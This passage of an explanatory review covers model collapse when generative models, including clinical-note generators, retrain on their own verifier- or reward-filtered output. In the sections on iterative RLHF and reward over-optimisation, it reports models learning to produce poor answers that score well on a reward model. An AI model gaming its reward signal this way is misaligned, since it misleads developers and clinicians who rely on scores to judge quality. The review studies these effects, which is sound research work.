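| 110 to 130 | 120 (correct) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 111 to 131 | 121 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
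| 113 to 133 | 123 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

A verifier that is off by 1 cuts the error by about 40% in one round, but further rounds erase the entire gain. A verifier that is off by 3 does harm immediately. Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most realistic case, which seems right for a reward model that developers have tested and found useful.

### Why repeated rounds end at the verifier's centre

The long-run errors in the table follow from a second theorem. After *k* rounds, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's centre is at most

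ρ²ᵏ × (starting squared distance) + pσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds *j*, *n_j* is the number of accepted examples per direction in round *j*, *p* is the number of directions, and ρ is a constant below 1. The starting distance shrinks by a constant factor each round. The sum collects the sampling noise from each round, which fades away if the accepted datasets keep growing. In the blood pressure example, ρ is about 0.29, so every round removes at least 71% of the remaining distance to the centre.

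The true value does not appear in this bound. The original real data affect only the starting distance, and their influence disappears over repeated rounds. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but does not change where it converges. Without a verifier, the estimate wanders as sampling errors accumulate, which is the usual way models collapse. Even a perfect verifier needs several rounds, because one round removes only part of the original error, even with unlimited data.

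Yi and colleagues prove that if a verifier rejects values that are too high but never any that are too low, the estimate drifts downwards without limit. A clinical checker that rejected notes for overlooking disease but never for overstating it would be similarly one-sided.

In simulations with eight weights, 100 real examples and 800 generated ones, the pattern of gains and losses closely matched the one-round theorem. A 60-round run with a biased verifier ended at the verifier's centre. The result also held with randomly drawn features and with different shapes for the verifier's accepted region.

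In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) deliberately train a filter to exert a similar pull, moving estimates towards those obtained from examples labelled as good. The result is therefore only as accurate as the labels. They say this prevents collapse with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that the noise fades to zero over successive rounds, which a constant sample size would not normally achieve. They also work only with simple probability distributions.

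### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their generator was a conditional variational autoencoder, a small model that generates images of a requested digit. They first trained it on only 500 real images. The verifier was a separate network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the strongest version was trained on all 60,000 real images. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier scored as most realistic and retrained the generator on those.

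They applied the 10% quota to each digit separately. Otherwise, they explain, digits that are easy to generate would have dominated the training set. The quota prevents this drift, which is the same as in the opening illustration, by giving every digit the same acceptance rate.

After 40 rounds, the best model reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 21.17. FID compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without the verifier made the images much worse. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued early or declined.

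Most of the improvement appears to come from the verifier's extra data. The verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, and its selections passed some of that information to the generator. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. In medicine, the equivalent would be a reward model trained on 120 times as many real cases as the generator, and that many cases of a rare disease probably don't exist.

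The quota did not protect variety within each digit. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the 500 starting images and partly to the verifier, which rejected more of the forms that were harder to generate. Since every digit had the same quota, the forms lost must have been unusual ways of writing each digit. A medical quota by disease would likewise not protect unusual presentations of each disease.

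The negative evidence lower bound (negative ELBO), which measures how well a model accounts for real images, also supports this concern. Lower is again better, and in longer runs it improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for a model trained on all the real images. FID kept improving over the same period as the images became sharper, so a developer who looked only at FID would have continued past the point where negative ELBO began to worsen.

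For text, Yi and colleagues used XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They took the set-up of a single-round experiment on verification by Feng and colleagues and ran it for 15 rounds. They first trained a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on 12.5% of the data. In each round the model summarised the training articles, and they kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. The test score rose at first and then levelled off with filtering, but fluctuated around its starting value without it.

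This result is weaker evidence for medicine than the result on digits, because the verifier could compare each output with a human-written summary of the same article, and the model was given real articles in every round. Neither condition holds when a model invents a patient and writes the discharge summary.

### What happens when selection maximises a score

Yi and colleagues ask whether the estimate approaches the truth. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) instead follow the whole distribution of outputs when people or a reward model choose the ones they prefer. Their setup has no quota and is closer to how developers use reward-model filtering.

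In each round the generator produces *K* candidates, and the curator picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where *r* is the candidate's reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry model to *K* candidates. It is a softer version of best of *n*, because the highest-scoring candidate does not always win. The next model trains on the winners. If it learns their distribution perfectly and *K* is very large, the probability of an output *x* changes as follows:

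new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

The opening illustration uses the same calculation, with the acceptance rate in place of e^r. The effect is weaker for smaller *K*, and no output can become more than *K* times as probable in one round.

The average of e^r then rises in every round in which the rewards differ at all. Suppose *Q* stands for e^r. Each output's weight in the new average is proportional to its own *Q*, so the new average is the old average of *Q*² divided by the old average of *Q*. This equals the old average plus the variance of *Q* divided by that average. In the illustration, the average acceptance rate is 0.59 and its variance is 0.0019, so the average rises by 0.0019/0.59, or 0.3 percentage points, in the first round. For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the increase is at least

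(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^(r_max)

where *r*_max is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The average can never exceed e^(r_max), so the increases have to die out. Each one is at least proportional to the variance, so the variance has to fall to zero as well.

When the variance reaches zero, all remaining outputs have the same reward, but they can still differ from one another. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process converges on the initial model's highest-scoring outputs, in their original proportions, and that all other outputs disappear. The proof assumes that the initial model gives those highest-scoring outputs a nonzero probability. Typical and atypical presentations of a disease would both survive indefinitely if the reward model gave them the same top score, but if it scored the atypical ones slightly lower, their share would go to zero, however accurate the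 notes were.

Repeated selection is also closely related to reinforcement learning. When *K* is very large, *t* rounds have the same effect as maximising the reward with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for moving away from the initial model. A developer who runs more rounds therefore lets the model move further from the original, perhaps without noticing.

Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated selection on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, including planes. In each of ten rounds, their generator produced 50,000 images and selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. A second test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it had chosen. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the class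 shares grew steadily more unequal as the average reward rose. A medical reward model could have the same effect on patient groups even if it never received sex or ethnicity as an input.

### What real data guarantee

The same paper proves two results for training sets that mix real data with selected output. First, the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the real data, by an amount that depends on the spread of rewards. Second, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data, but only if real data makes up more than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the training set. With four candidates, that means more than 75% real data, which few people who use generated data because they are short of real data could supply.

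This limit on distance is also loose. With four candidates and 80% real data, it allows a divergence of 1.39 nats, more than twice the maximum for one round of best-of-4 selection with no real data.

For rare diseases, a more useful guarantee is that mixing in real data sets a minimum for their share of the training set. If a quarter of every training set is real and 5% of the real notes concern a disease, then at least 1.25% of the training set concerns it, even if the filter rejects every generated note about it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, where two-thirds of the images in each round were real, the class shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

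Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, later worked out where such a mixed loop settles. For very large *K*, an output's final probability is its probability in the real data multiplied by

f / (1 − (1 − f) × Q/c)

where *f* is the real-data share, *Q* is the output's average e^r, and *c* is the average of *Q* over the final distribution. Using the acceptance rates from the opening illustration for *Q* gives the 2.5% in the table. In this idealised case any positive real-data share is enough for convergence, provided the real data include some top-scoring outputs. For finite *K*, their proof again needs a share above (*K* − 1)/*K*, and they leave open whether the loop converges with less.

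### Divided, hostile and changing preferences

Zhao and colleagues focus on raters who disagree. They add random variation to each candidate's reward and show that, without real data, the loop still converges but is unstable. If two kinds of note have almost the same average reward, a tiny shift in the scores can change which one takes over completely. With enough real data in the mix, the outcome changes only gradually with the scores.

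In this model, disagreement among raters can make a note more likely to be selected. With many candidates, selection depends on the average of e^r over raters, which gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose nine raters give an unusual but correct note a reward of 0, while a specialist gives it 3. Its average e^r is 2.9, compared with 1.35 for a bland note that all ten rate at 0.3, although both have the same average reward. A specialist minority could therefore keep unusual notes from disappearing. The unusual note would lose this advantage if the reward model had already averaged the ten ratings to 0.3.

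Curators can also be careless or malicious. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction of them choose according to a different reward. The outcome depends on the covariance between the exponentials of the two rewards. The true reward keeps rising if this covariance is positive, but if it is negative, the true reward may fluctuate or move away from its maximum, and mixing in real data no longer ensures an improvement over the real data.

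Wei and Zhang consider competing companies, but their result also applies to honest mistakes. A covariance is an average over all outputs, so common cases dominate it. A reward model could agree with specialists on the 99% of notes that describe ordinary illness and systematically disagree on the other 1%, and the covariance would still be clearly positive. The theorem would then ensure that the average rises but provide very little information about the rare cases.

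*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that gradually shift towards whatever the generator produces. This creates a second feedback loop that can lock in an early preference. When curators initially preferred planes, the share of planes from a CIFAR-10 generator rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds without real data. An initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. When 90% of each training set was real, the image classes stayed close to equal shares in both runs.

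The theorem guarantees that every starting point leads to the same outcome, but only under a far stricter condition than this experiment suggests is needed. With the experiment's settings, the guarantee would apply only if fewer than about one in ten billion examples were generated. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants reflect the worst case, so the practical evidence for stability comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

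The paper's most practical idea is to choose the real data deliberately. The goal was for each of four expensive classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) to keep at least an 8% share. When half the training set was real and the real data represented all classes equally, the four classes' shares ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third was real but the real data included more of the expensive classes, their shares ended at 8.4% to 11.3%, and collection cost about 7% more. Equal representation with 80% real data also met the target, but it cost about 50% more than the tailored set. For a hospital with limited access to real notes, collecting extra rare-disease notes may be a better use of resources than collecting more notes in general.

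### Which assumptions fail for clinical text

Yi and colleagues measure success by the distance to a single set of true weights, and they acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for language. One almost certainly doesn't exist for clinical notes, which have many acceptable versions, so the error formulas don't apply to clinical text. The broader conclusion that repeated filtering moves a model towards the verifier's standard depends less on this assumption, and the digit and news experiments are consistent with it.

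Their proof also assumes a quota of the same number of accepted examples for every direction in the data, which they compare to collecting data separately on topics such as politics, sports and mathematics. The digit experiment likewise keeps the same share of each digit. Their results are therefore most relevant to a medical developer who fixes the number of notes per disease. Without such a quota, Ferbach and colleagues' result is the better guide, and it is much less favourable to rare cases.

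A fixed verifier is realistic for a short project in which the developer trains a reward model only once. Even then, medical knowledge changes, and an old reward model would keep favouring notes that follow old practice. Many developers update their reward models, and some, such as DeepSeek, let the model in training judge its own answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses what happens when developers retrain the reward model on the current model's output. Standard training ignores how the model's current answers will affect the next reward model. The model learns to produce poor answers that score well, and feedback on those answers can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them. In small experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

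Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning and may not transfer exactly to selection, but something similar could plausibly happen with rare diseases. If filtering has already removed most notes about a disease, a reward model retrained on the current output will have few examples of it to learn from and may become worse at scoring the notes that remain.

The proofs discussed so far also assume a closed loop, with one model training on its own output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's output as well as their own. More curation always brings an isolated model closer to its users' preferences, but with two models it can have a weaker or even opposite effect, because changes in one model return to it through the other. Medical software from different companies could interact this way through shared patient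 records, although the paper has no clinical data.

In their proofs about selected data, Ferbach and colleagues also assume that each new model reproduces its training distribution exactly. In practice, sampling error can remove a rare disease from the data much sooner than the formulas predict. Pretraining can counteract this loss. If the developer restarts every round from the same pretrained model, as in the more stable of Proskurina and colleagues' loops, the model may keep using its general medical knowledge to produce cases that the selected data lack.

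Finally, in the loops without real data, new information enters after the start only through the verifier's choices. Many medical projects are less isolated. Clinicians may correct the generated notes, and developers may add new real cases or put passages from current guidelines in the prompts. Each of these can restore something that selection has removed. A team that has only generated notes has much less protection. If its filter accepts a disease even slightly less often than others and the team sets no quota, the disease's share will keep falling for as long as the team repeats the process.

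## Experiments on general language models, with and without selection

When language models train on unselected model output, their average performance over many rounds depends mostly on whether the developer keeps the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on the accumulated data, including the original stories.

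The table shows the loss on original stories held back for testing. Loss here is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | First model (original stories) | Fourth model, accumulating | Fourth model, replacing | Tenth model, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
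| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

With replacement, the perplexity of the smallest model rose from about 6 to 18 over ten rounds. At a temperature of 0.3, it reached about 19,000. Lowering the temperature therefore did far more damage than adding rounds, although a developer might do it to get cleaner text.

The improvement with accumulation probably came more from longer training than from the generated stories. In a smaller test with a fifth of TinyStories, one pass over the original text gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three generated datasets lowered it to 2.28. Three passes over the original text alone gave 1.99. Accumulation prevented the damage, but reusing the original stories could have produced a better model.

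Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. If each model trains only on the newest data, every round adds the same amount of noise, and after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest dataset makes up only 1/*k* of the data in round *k*, so its noise adds only 1/*k*² to the squared error. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

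which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same pattern in much larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and responses. They also tested a compromise, keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. With this method, the loss rose more than with full accumulation but usually levelled off.

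A fixed-size sample can still lose rare cases. Suppose a team starts with 10,000 real notes, 50 of them about one disease, and adds 10,000 generated notes in each of nine rounds. A random sample of 10,000 from the final pool of 100,000 would contain about five of those 50 notes.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Even with full accumulation, rare features such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear from the generated faces, though major features such as gender still varied. The model could still reproduce glasses and hats when it reconstructed a real photograph, so it had not lost the ability to draw them. A medical model might similarly be able to describe a rare disease on request but almost never write about it otherwise. TinyStories is a poor test of whether rare cases survive, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "original"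 stories in a small child's vocabulary, which leaves few rare cases to lose.

### Whether the collapse experiments are realistic

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most dramatic collapse results come from unrealistic set-ups. They list five trends in how leading companies pretrain models: computing power is growing, datasets are growing, data quality is improving, generated data are accumulating alongside real data, and the share of real data is falling. They give more weight to studies that match these conditions, and therefore do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit.

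Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote both of the accumulation studies above, so these are not independent confirmations, but Wu and colleagues found similar results with interacting models. A hospital project may meet few of the five conditions. For example, its dataset may stay small, and its generator may stay the same for years.

The argument also concerns average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody has worked out how accumulating data affects other forms of collapse, such as the loss of rare cases. They analyse a standard example in which a developer repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The centre wanders and the spread shrinks. The wandering makes the average error grow without limit, while the shrinking, which removes the rare values, adds only a limited amount. A developer who prevented the wandering could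 therefore get an acceptable average error and still lose the rare values.

### How much harm a small generated share can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give the strongest reply to the optimists. They prove that in linear regression, even 1% generated data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. For a large dataset, the error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

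where σ² is the noise in the labels, *d* is the number of weights to learn, *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the generated share, and *c*² measures how far the generated data depart from the real relationship. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not.

Under the theorem, a generated share of 1% leaves an error of only 0.0001 if σ² and *c*² both equal 1. The ordinary sampling error is larger than this until the developer has 10,000 examples per weight. If half the data is generated, the remaining error is 0.25, which exceeds the sampling error once there are more than four examples per weight. The second case is closer to medicine, where most of the projects in Rao and colleagues' review trained on generated data alone.

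Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model on BabiStories, another collection of model-written children's stories, had it write new stories, and mixed the two sets. Moderate amounts of GPT-2's text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expect the improvement to eventually stop or nearly stop, but observed only the slowdown.

The theorem from Dohmatob and colleagues is compatible with the results on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error stays below a limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues compare the error with that of a model trained on the same amount of purely real data. A model's error can therefore stay below a limit over many rounds of training and still be permanently higher than it would have been with real data alone.

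Kazdan and colleagues tested when generated examples stop being useful. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many combinations of real and generated HelpSteer2 responses. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding roughly 1,000 generated ones reduced the loss. With more than 1,024, adding generated data almost always increased it, and real data alone could beat mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

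The threshold of 1,024, below which generated data help, refers to the whole dataset. Nobody knows whether it applies to each disease separately, so generated data may not help with rare diseases, even though most have far fewer recorded cases than that in any one hospital. Kazdan and colleagues also introduced an avoidable flaw into the generated data by discarding every response longer than 512 tokens. This removed 45,000 of 100,000 responses, so part of the harm may have come from training on too many short ones.

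How synthetic text is generated matters at least as much as its share of the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters in a single round. Some of the generated text was web pages that a model had rewritten, and some was textbook chapters that it had written from a few keywords or an outline. When the dataset was large, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on the generated textbooks did clearly worse than those trained only on web text. Adding the textbooks to web text helped somewhat when they made up one-third of the mixture but hurt when they made up two-thirds.

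*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (October 2026) also supports moderate rewriting at a larger scale. Among models trained with 10²² operations each, the one with 32% rewritten text beat the one with none on most benchmarks. By contrast, *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) found that performance fell as the share of generated text rose, and that this text repeated certain short word sequences too often. Its remedy was to start from human text and change only individual tokens.

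A plausible explanation is that rewriting preserves the variety of the real documents, while the variety of invented text depends on what the generator happens to produce. On this evidence, rewriting real notes would be the better choice in medicine, but it reintroduces the privacy risk that leads many teams to invent patients.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Selection can reduce the *c*² in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula by removing bad examples. A few months earlier, several of the same researchers had studied how accurate a verifier must be for a model to learn from the examples the verifier accepts (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Model Collapse*).

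Their theory concerns a simple problem with two classes, in which a generator labels examples and gets a fraction *p* of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The correct examples outnumber the wrong ones after filtering if (1 − *p*) × φ is greater than *p* × ψ, which is the same as

p < φ / (φ + ψ)

The right-hand side is the paper's measure of verifier quality, and it acts as a threshold. With unlimited generated data, a classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and learns the labels backwards if the error rate is above it. A verifier that keeps correct and wrong examples equally often has a threshold of 50%. One that keeps 80% of the correct examples and 40% of the wrong ones has a threshold of 67%, so a verifier can make quite a few mistakes and still be useful.

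Feng and colleagues then tested verification on two practical tasks. In one, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. In the other, a Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Training on unselected output made both models worse, but even imperfect verifiers could prevent this, and the quality measure correlated strongly with final performance. Feng and colleagues ran a single round of training, which Yi and colleagues later extended to 15 rounds with a smaller model.

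A threshold can look good overall but be bad for a rare disease. In an invented example, 1% of the generated notes concern a rare disease. The generator gets the diagnosis wrong in 20% of ordinary notes and 50% of rare-disease notes. The verifier keeps 80% of the correct ordinary notes and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 50% of the correct rare-disease notes, because they look unusual, and 60% of the wrong ones.

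| Notes | Generator's error rate | Verifier's threshold | Correct notes after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| Rare disease | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| All together | 20% | 66% | 89% |

Filtering has reduced the share of correct notes about the rare disease from 50% to 45%, so a model trained on them would learn more from wrong diagnoses than from right ones. A developer who measured only the figures in the last row would miss this and see a large margin of safety. The theory does not cover this mixture, but developers could do the same calculation for each disease if clinicians label enough generated notes.

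### Constant and growing amounts of selected data

Yang and colleagues tested whether the amount of selected data should grow from round to round. In the mathematics experiment, Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to school problems at three levels of difficulty, a program kept those with the correct final answer, and the model trained on them. The amount of data added each round either stayed constant, grew steadily or doubled. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. For the constant and steadily growing schedules, it shows results for the largest amounts they tried.

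| Problems | Before training | Constant | Steady growth | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.60 | 64.04 | 64.24 | 65.66 |
| One extra clause | 34.98 | 41.66 | 40.84 | 47.26 |
| Two extra clauses | 15.72 | 18.81 | 19.17 | 20.65 |

Doubling gave the best result at every level, while steady growth barely differed from the largest constant amount. In a second experiment, which removed noise from images of handwritten digits, constant amounts helped at first, then stopped helping, and eventually made the model worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They report no such decline in mathematics, where every constant amount left the model better than before training.

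*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for unselected data. If each round estimates an average from *n* values generated by the previous round, the squared error after ten rounds is ten times the original. If the amount of data doubles every round, the error never exceeds twice the original. But doubling soon becomes impractical if people need to check the data, because a team that began with 5,000 notes would need more than five million after ten doublings.

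The mathematics experiment is also somewhat reassuring about hard cases, because performance improved even on the hardest problems. These were a tenth of all the problems and, if the program accepted solutions at the rates in the "before training" column, only about 3% of the first selected dataset. Every round used the same mix of problems, which kept their share from shrinking repeatedly. A medical developer could get the same protection by keeping the number of prompts for each disease the same in every round.

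Both experiments had a nearly perfect verifier, because the program had the correct answers to the mathematics problems and could compare each cleaned digit with the original image. They therefore provide good evidence about how much selected data to use, but little about selection by a learned reward model, which most clinical free text requires.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A learned reward model adds another problem, over-optimisation, in which its score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers mostly removes bad ones, but choosing the highest-scoring of 4,000 increasingly selects answers that the reward model has overrated.

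Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not ask people to judge enough answers, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. For best of *n*, true quality followed the formula

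gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, the reward models were hardly better than chance, which is a discouraging number for anyone hoping to train one on a rare disease alone.

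The formula suggests that repeated rounds could be risky even if each round is mild. The best of four answers falls below percentile *u* with probability *u*⁴. If the next model learns the distribution of selected answers perfectly and the developer again takes the best of four, this becomes (*u*⁴)⁴, or *u*¹⁶. Two rounds of best of 4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best of 16, and five rounds to best of 1,024. The next table applies Gao and colleagues' formula with invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, calculating the divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

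| Rounds of best of 4 | Equivalent to best of | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 4,096 | −0.22 |

The reward model's score would rise in all six rounds, but true quality would peak after the second. A developer watching only the score would have no reason to stop there. Gao and colleagues did not retrain models on the selected answers, so applying their results to several rounds is an extrapolation. With a better reward model, the peak would come later.

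More recent work suggests that this problem remains but that better selection rules can reduce it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best of *n* can work very well if *n* is well chosen and the generator produces good answers often enough, but that it favors answers the scorer overrates when *n* is too large. They propose a more pessimistic rule that limits how strongly selection favors the highest scores, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as the number of candidates grows. Gauthier and colleagues' analysis showed that updating the reward model between rounds is a less certain remedy.

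To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs a measure of quality that was not used in the selection. In medicine, this usually requires clinicians to read a sample of the notes. If a disease accounts for 1% of the output, a random sample of 200 notes would contain two about it on average, so the reviewers would also have to sample rare diseases deliberately.

### Bias over repeated rounds

Bias can grow over repeated rounds of training on model output, even without a reward model. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles about US politics, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write continuations of passages from these articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and ran this process for ten rounds. They used a separate classifier to label the political leaning of each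 generated article.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier judged 46.8% of GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning. This rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of generated data. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles had almost disappeared, although they made up a third of the original data. Wang and colleagues always took the model's most probable continuation, which may have made the skew grow faster than it would with ordinary sampling.

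Text quality fell over the same rounds until the articles were largely incoherent. Perplexity still improved, because the models became very good at predicting their own repetitive text. Mixing in 10% of the real articles in every round prevented most of the quality loss and reduced the right-leaning share to 41.89% by the tenth round. Accumulating all the data had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes, but their evidence is mixed. In a second run, they trained only on centrist articles and kept 10% real data. Quality did not decline, while the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They count this as bias amplification, but the original training articles were all centrist, so the model may instead have been learning its data better.

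They also compared changes in the network's 9,216 neurons with changes in bias and quality. They linked 3,243 neurons to bias and 1,033 to quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the small overlap is consistent with bias and quality having separate causes. But at their significance level, about 460 neurons would appear in each group by chance, so many of the links may not be real.

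Their simulation is better evidence. It uses 100,000 samples per round, enough to make sampling error negligible, and weights each sample by its probability under the current model. This in effect squares the model's probabilities every round, so its most likely outputs become increasingly dominant. A filter that kept examples in proportion to their probability under the generator would have the same effect. A reward model that scores familiar-looking notes higher could have a similar effect, even with unlimited data.

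The simulation and the widening gap between women and men in one of Proskurina and colleagues' loops are together reasonable evidence that bias can grow without a general loss of quality. Neither study used a reward model. The closest test with selection is the image experiment in which Ferbach and colleagues rewarded a classifier's confidence.

Wang and colleagues could see the left-leaning articles disappear because they had labelled data in three equal groups and a classifier that scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising the groups. A medical team would need a similar tool for every disease and patient group it wanted to protect. For the rarest diseases, it may not have enough real notes to train one.

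## A controlled experiment on clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images

He et al. directly tested repeated training on model output in medicine. They built separate loops for clinical text, chest X-ray reports and X-ray images, and analysed more than 800,000 generated items. The study first appeared in January 2026 and was last revised on February 2. Most of the loops had no filter, so they mainly measure the damage that filtering would have to prevent. One set of experiments added a filter, but it was not a reward model.

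### How the loops worked

The first model in each loop trained on real hospital data and then generated a new dataset, usually of the same size. The next model trained only on that dataset, and the researchers repeated this for four rounds. Every round started from the original pretrained model, so any decline had to come from the training data rather than from errors that build up when the same model keeps training.

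| Task | Model | Real data at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Write radiology reports | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 216,307 chest X-ray reports |
| Write clinical notes | GPT-2 (124 million) | 790 notes from several specialties |
| Write eye-clinic records | Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | 1,000 records of glaucoma patients |
| Write discharge instructions for a given patient | GPT-2 medium (355 million) | 9,464 discharge summaries |
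| Write a report on a given X-ray | R2GenGPT (built on Llama 2, 7 billion) | 9,781 X-rays with reports |
| Draw chest X-rays | A small diffusion model | 5,534 chest X-rays |

Most of the data came from one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, while the glaucoma records came from Beijing. The synthetic images were generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. They were 128 by 128 pixels, much coarser than the X-rays radiologists read.

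### What disappeared from clinical text

In the loop on radiology reports, vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200 in four rounds. The researchers also searched the reports for ten findings. By the last round, masses, nodules and fractures were absent from their sample, while pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart remained. This fits Shumailov and colleagues' theory, which predicts that rare cases disappear first.

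The loop on 790 mixed clinical notes has the most complete figures.

| Text | Perplexity on real notes | Different words | Different medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 17.48 | 18,970 | 656 |
| Round 1 | 80.72 | 18,258 | 464 |
| Round 2 | 213.61 | 10,988 | 379 |
| Round 3 | 440.49 | 7,494 | 303 |
| Round 4 | 786.62 | 5,850 | 222 |

Medical terms disappeared faster than words in general. After one round, the generated notes had 96% as many different words as the real notes but only 71% as many medical terms, so a count of different words would have shown almost no change.

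Part of that first drop may only reflect shorter notes, which have room for fewer terms. The study also reports different words as a share of all words, and these figures imply totals of about 447,000 words for the real notes, 260,000 for round 1 and 288,000 for round 4. But the total grew slightly between rounds 1 and 4 while the number of medical terms more than halved, so length can't explain the later loss.

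The 45-fold rise in perplexity is far larger than the rise from 20 to 28 in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that only 632 of the real notes were available for training.

The sampling settings probably made things worse too. For the radiology reports, He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. If "fracture" ranks 51st where it belongs, the model cannot write it, and the next model's training data contains one fewer mention of a fracture. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already shown how much damage a low temperature can do when developers replace the training data each round.

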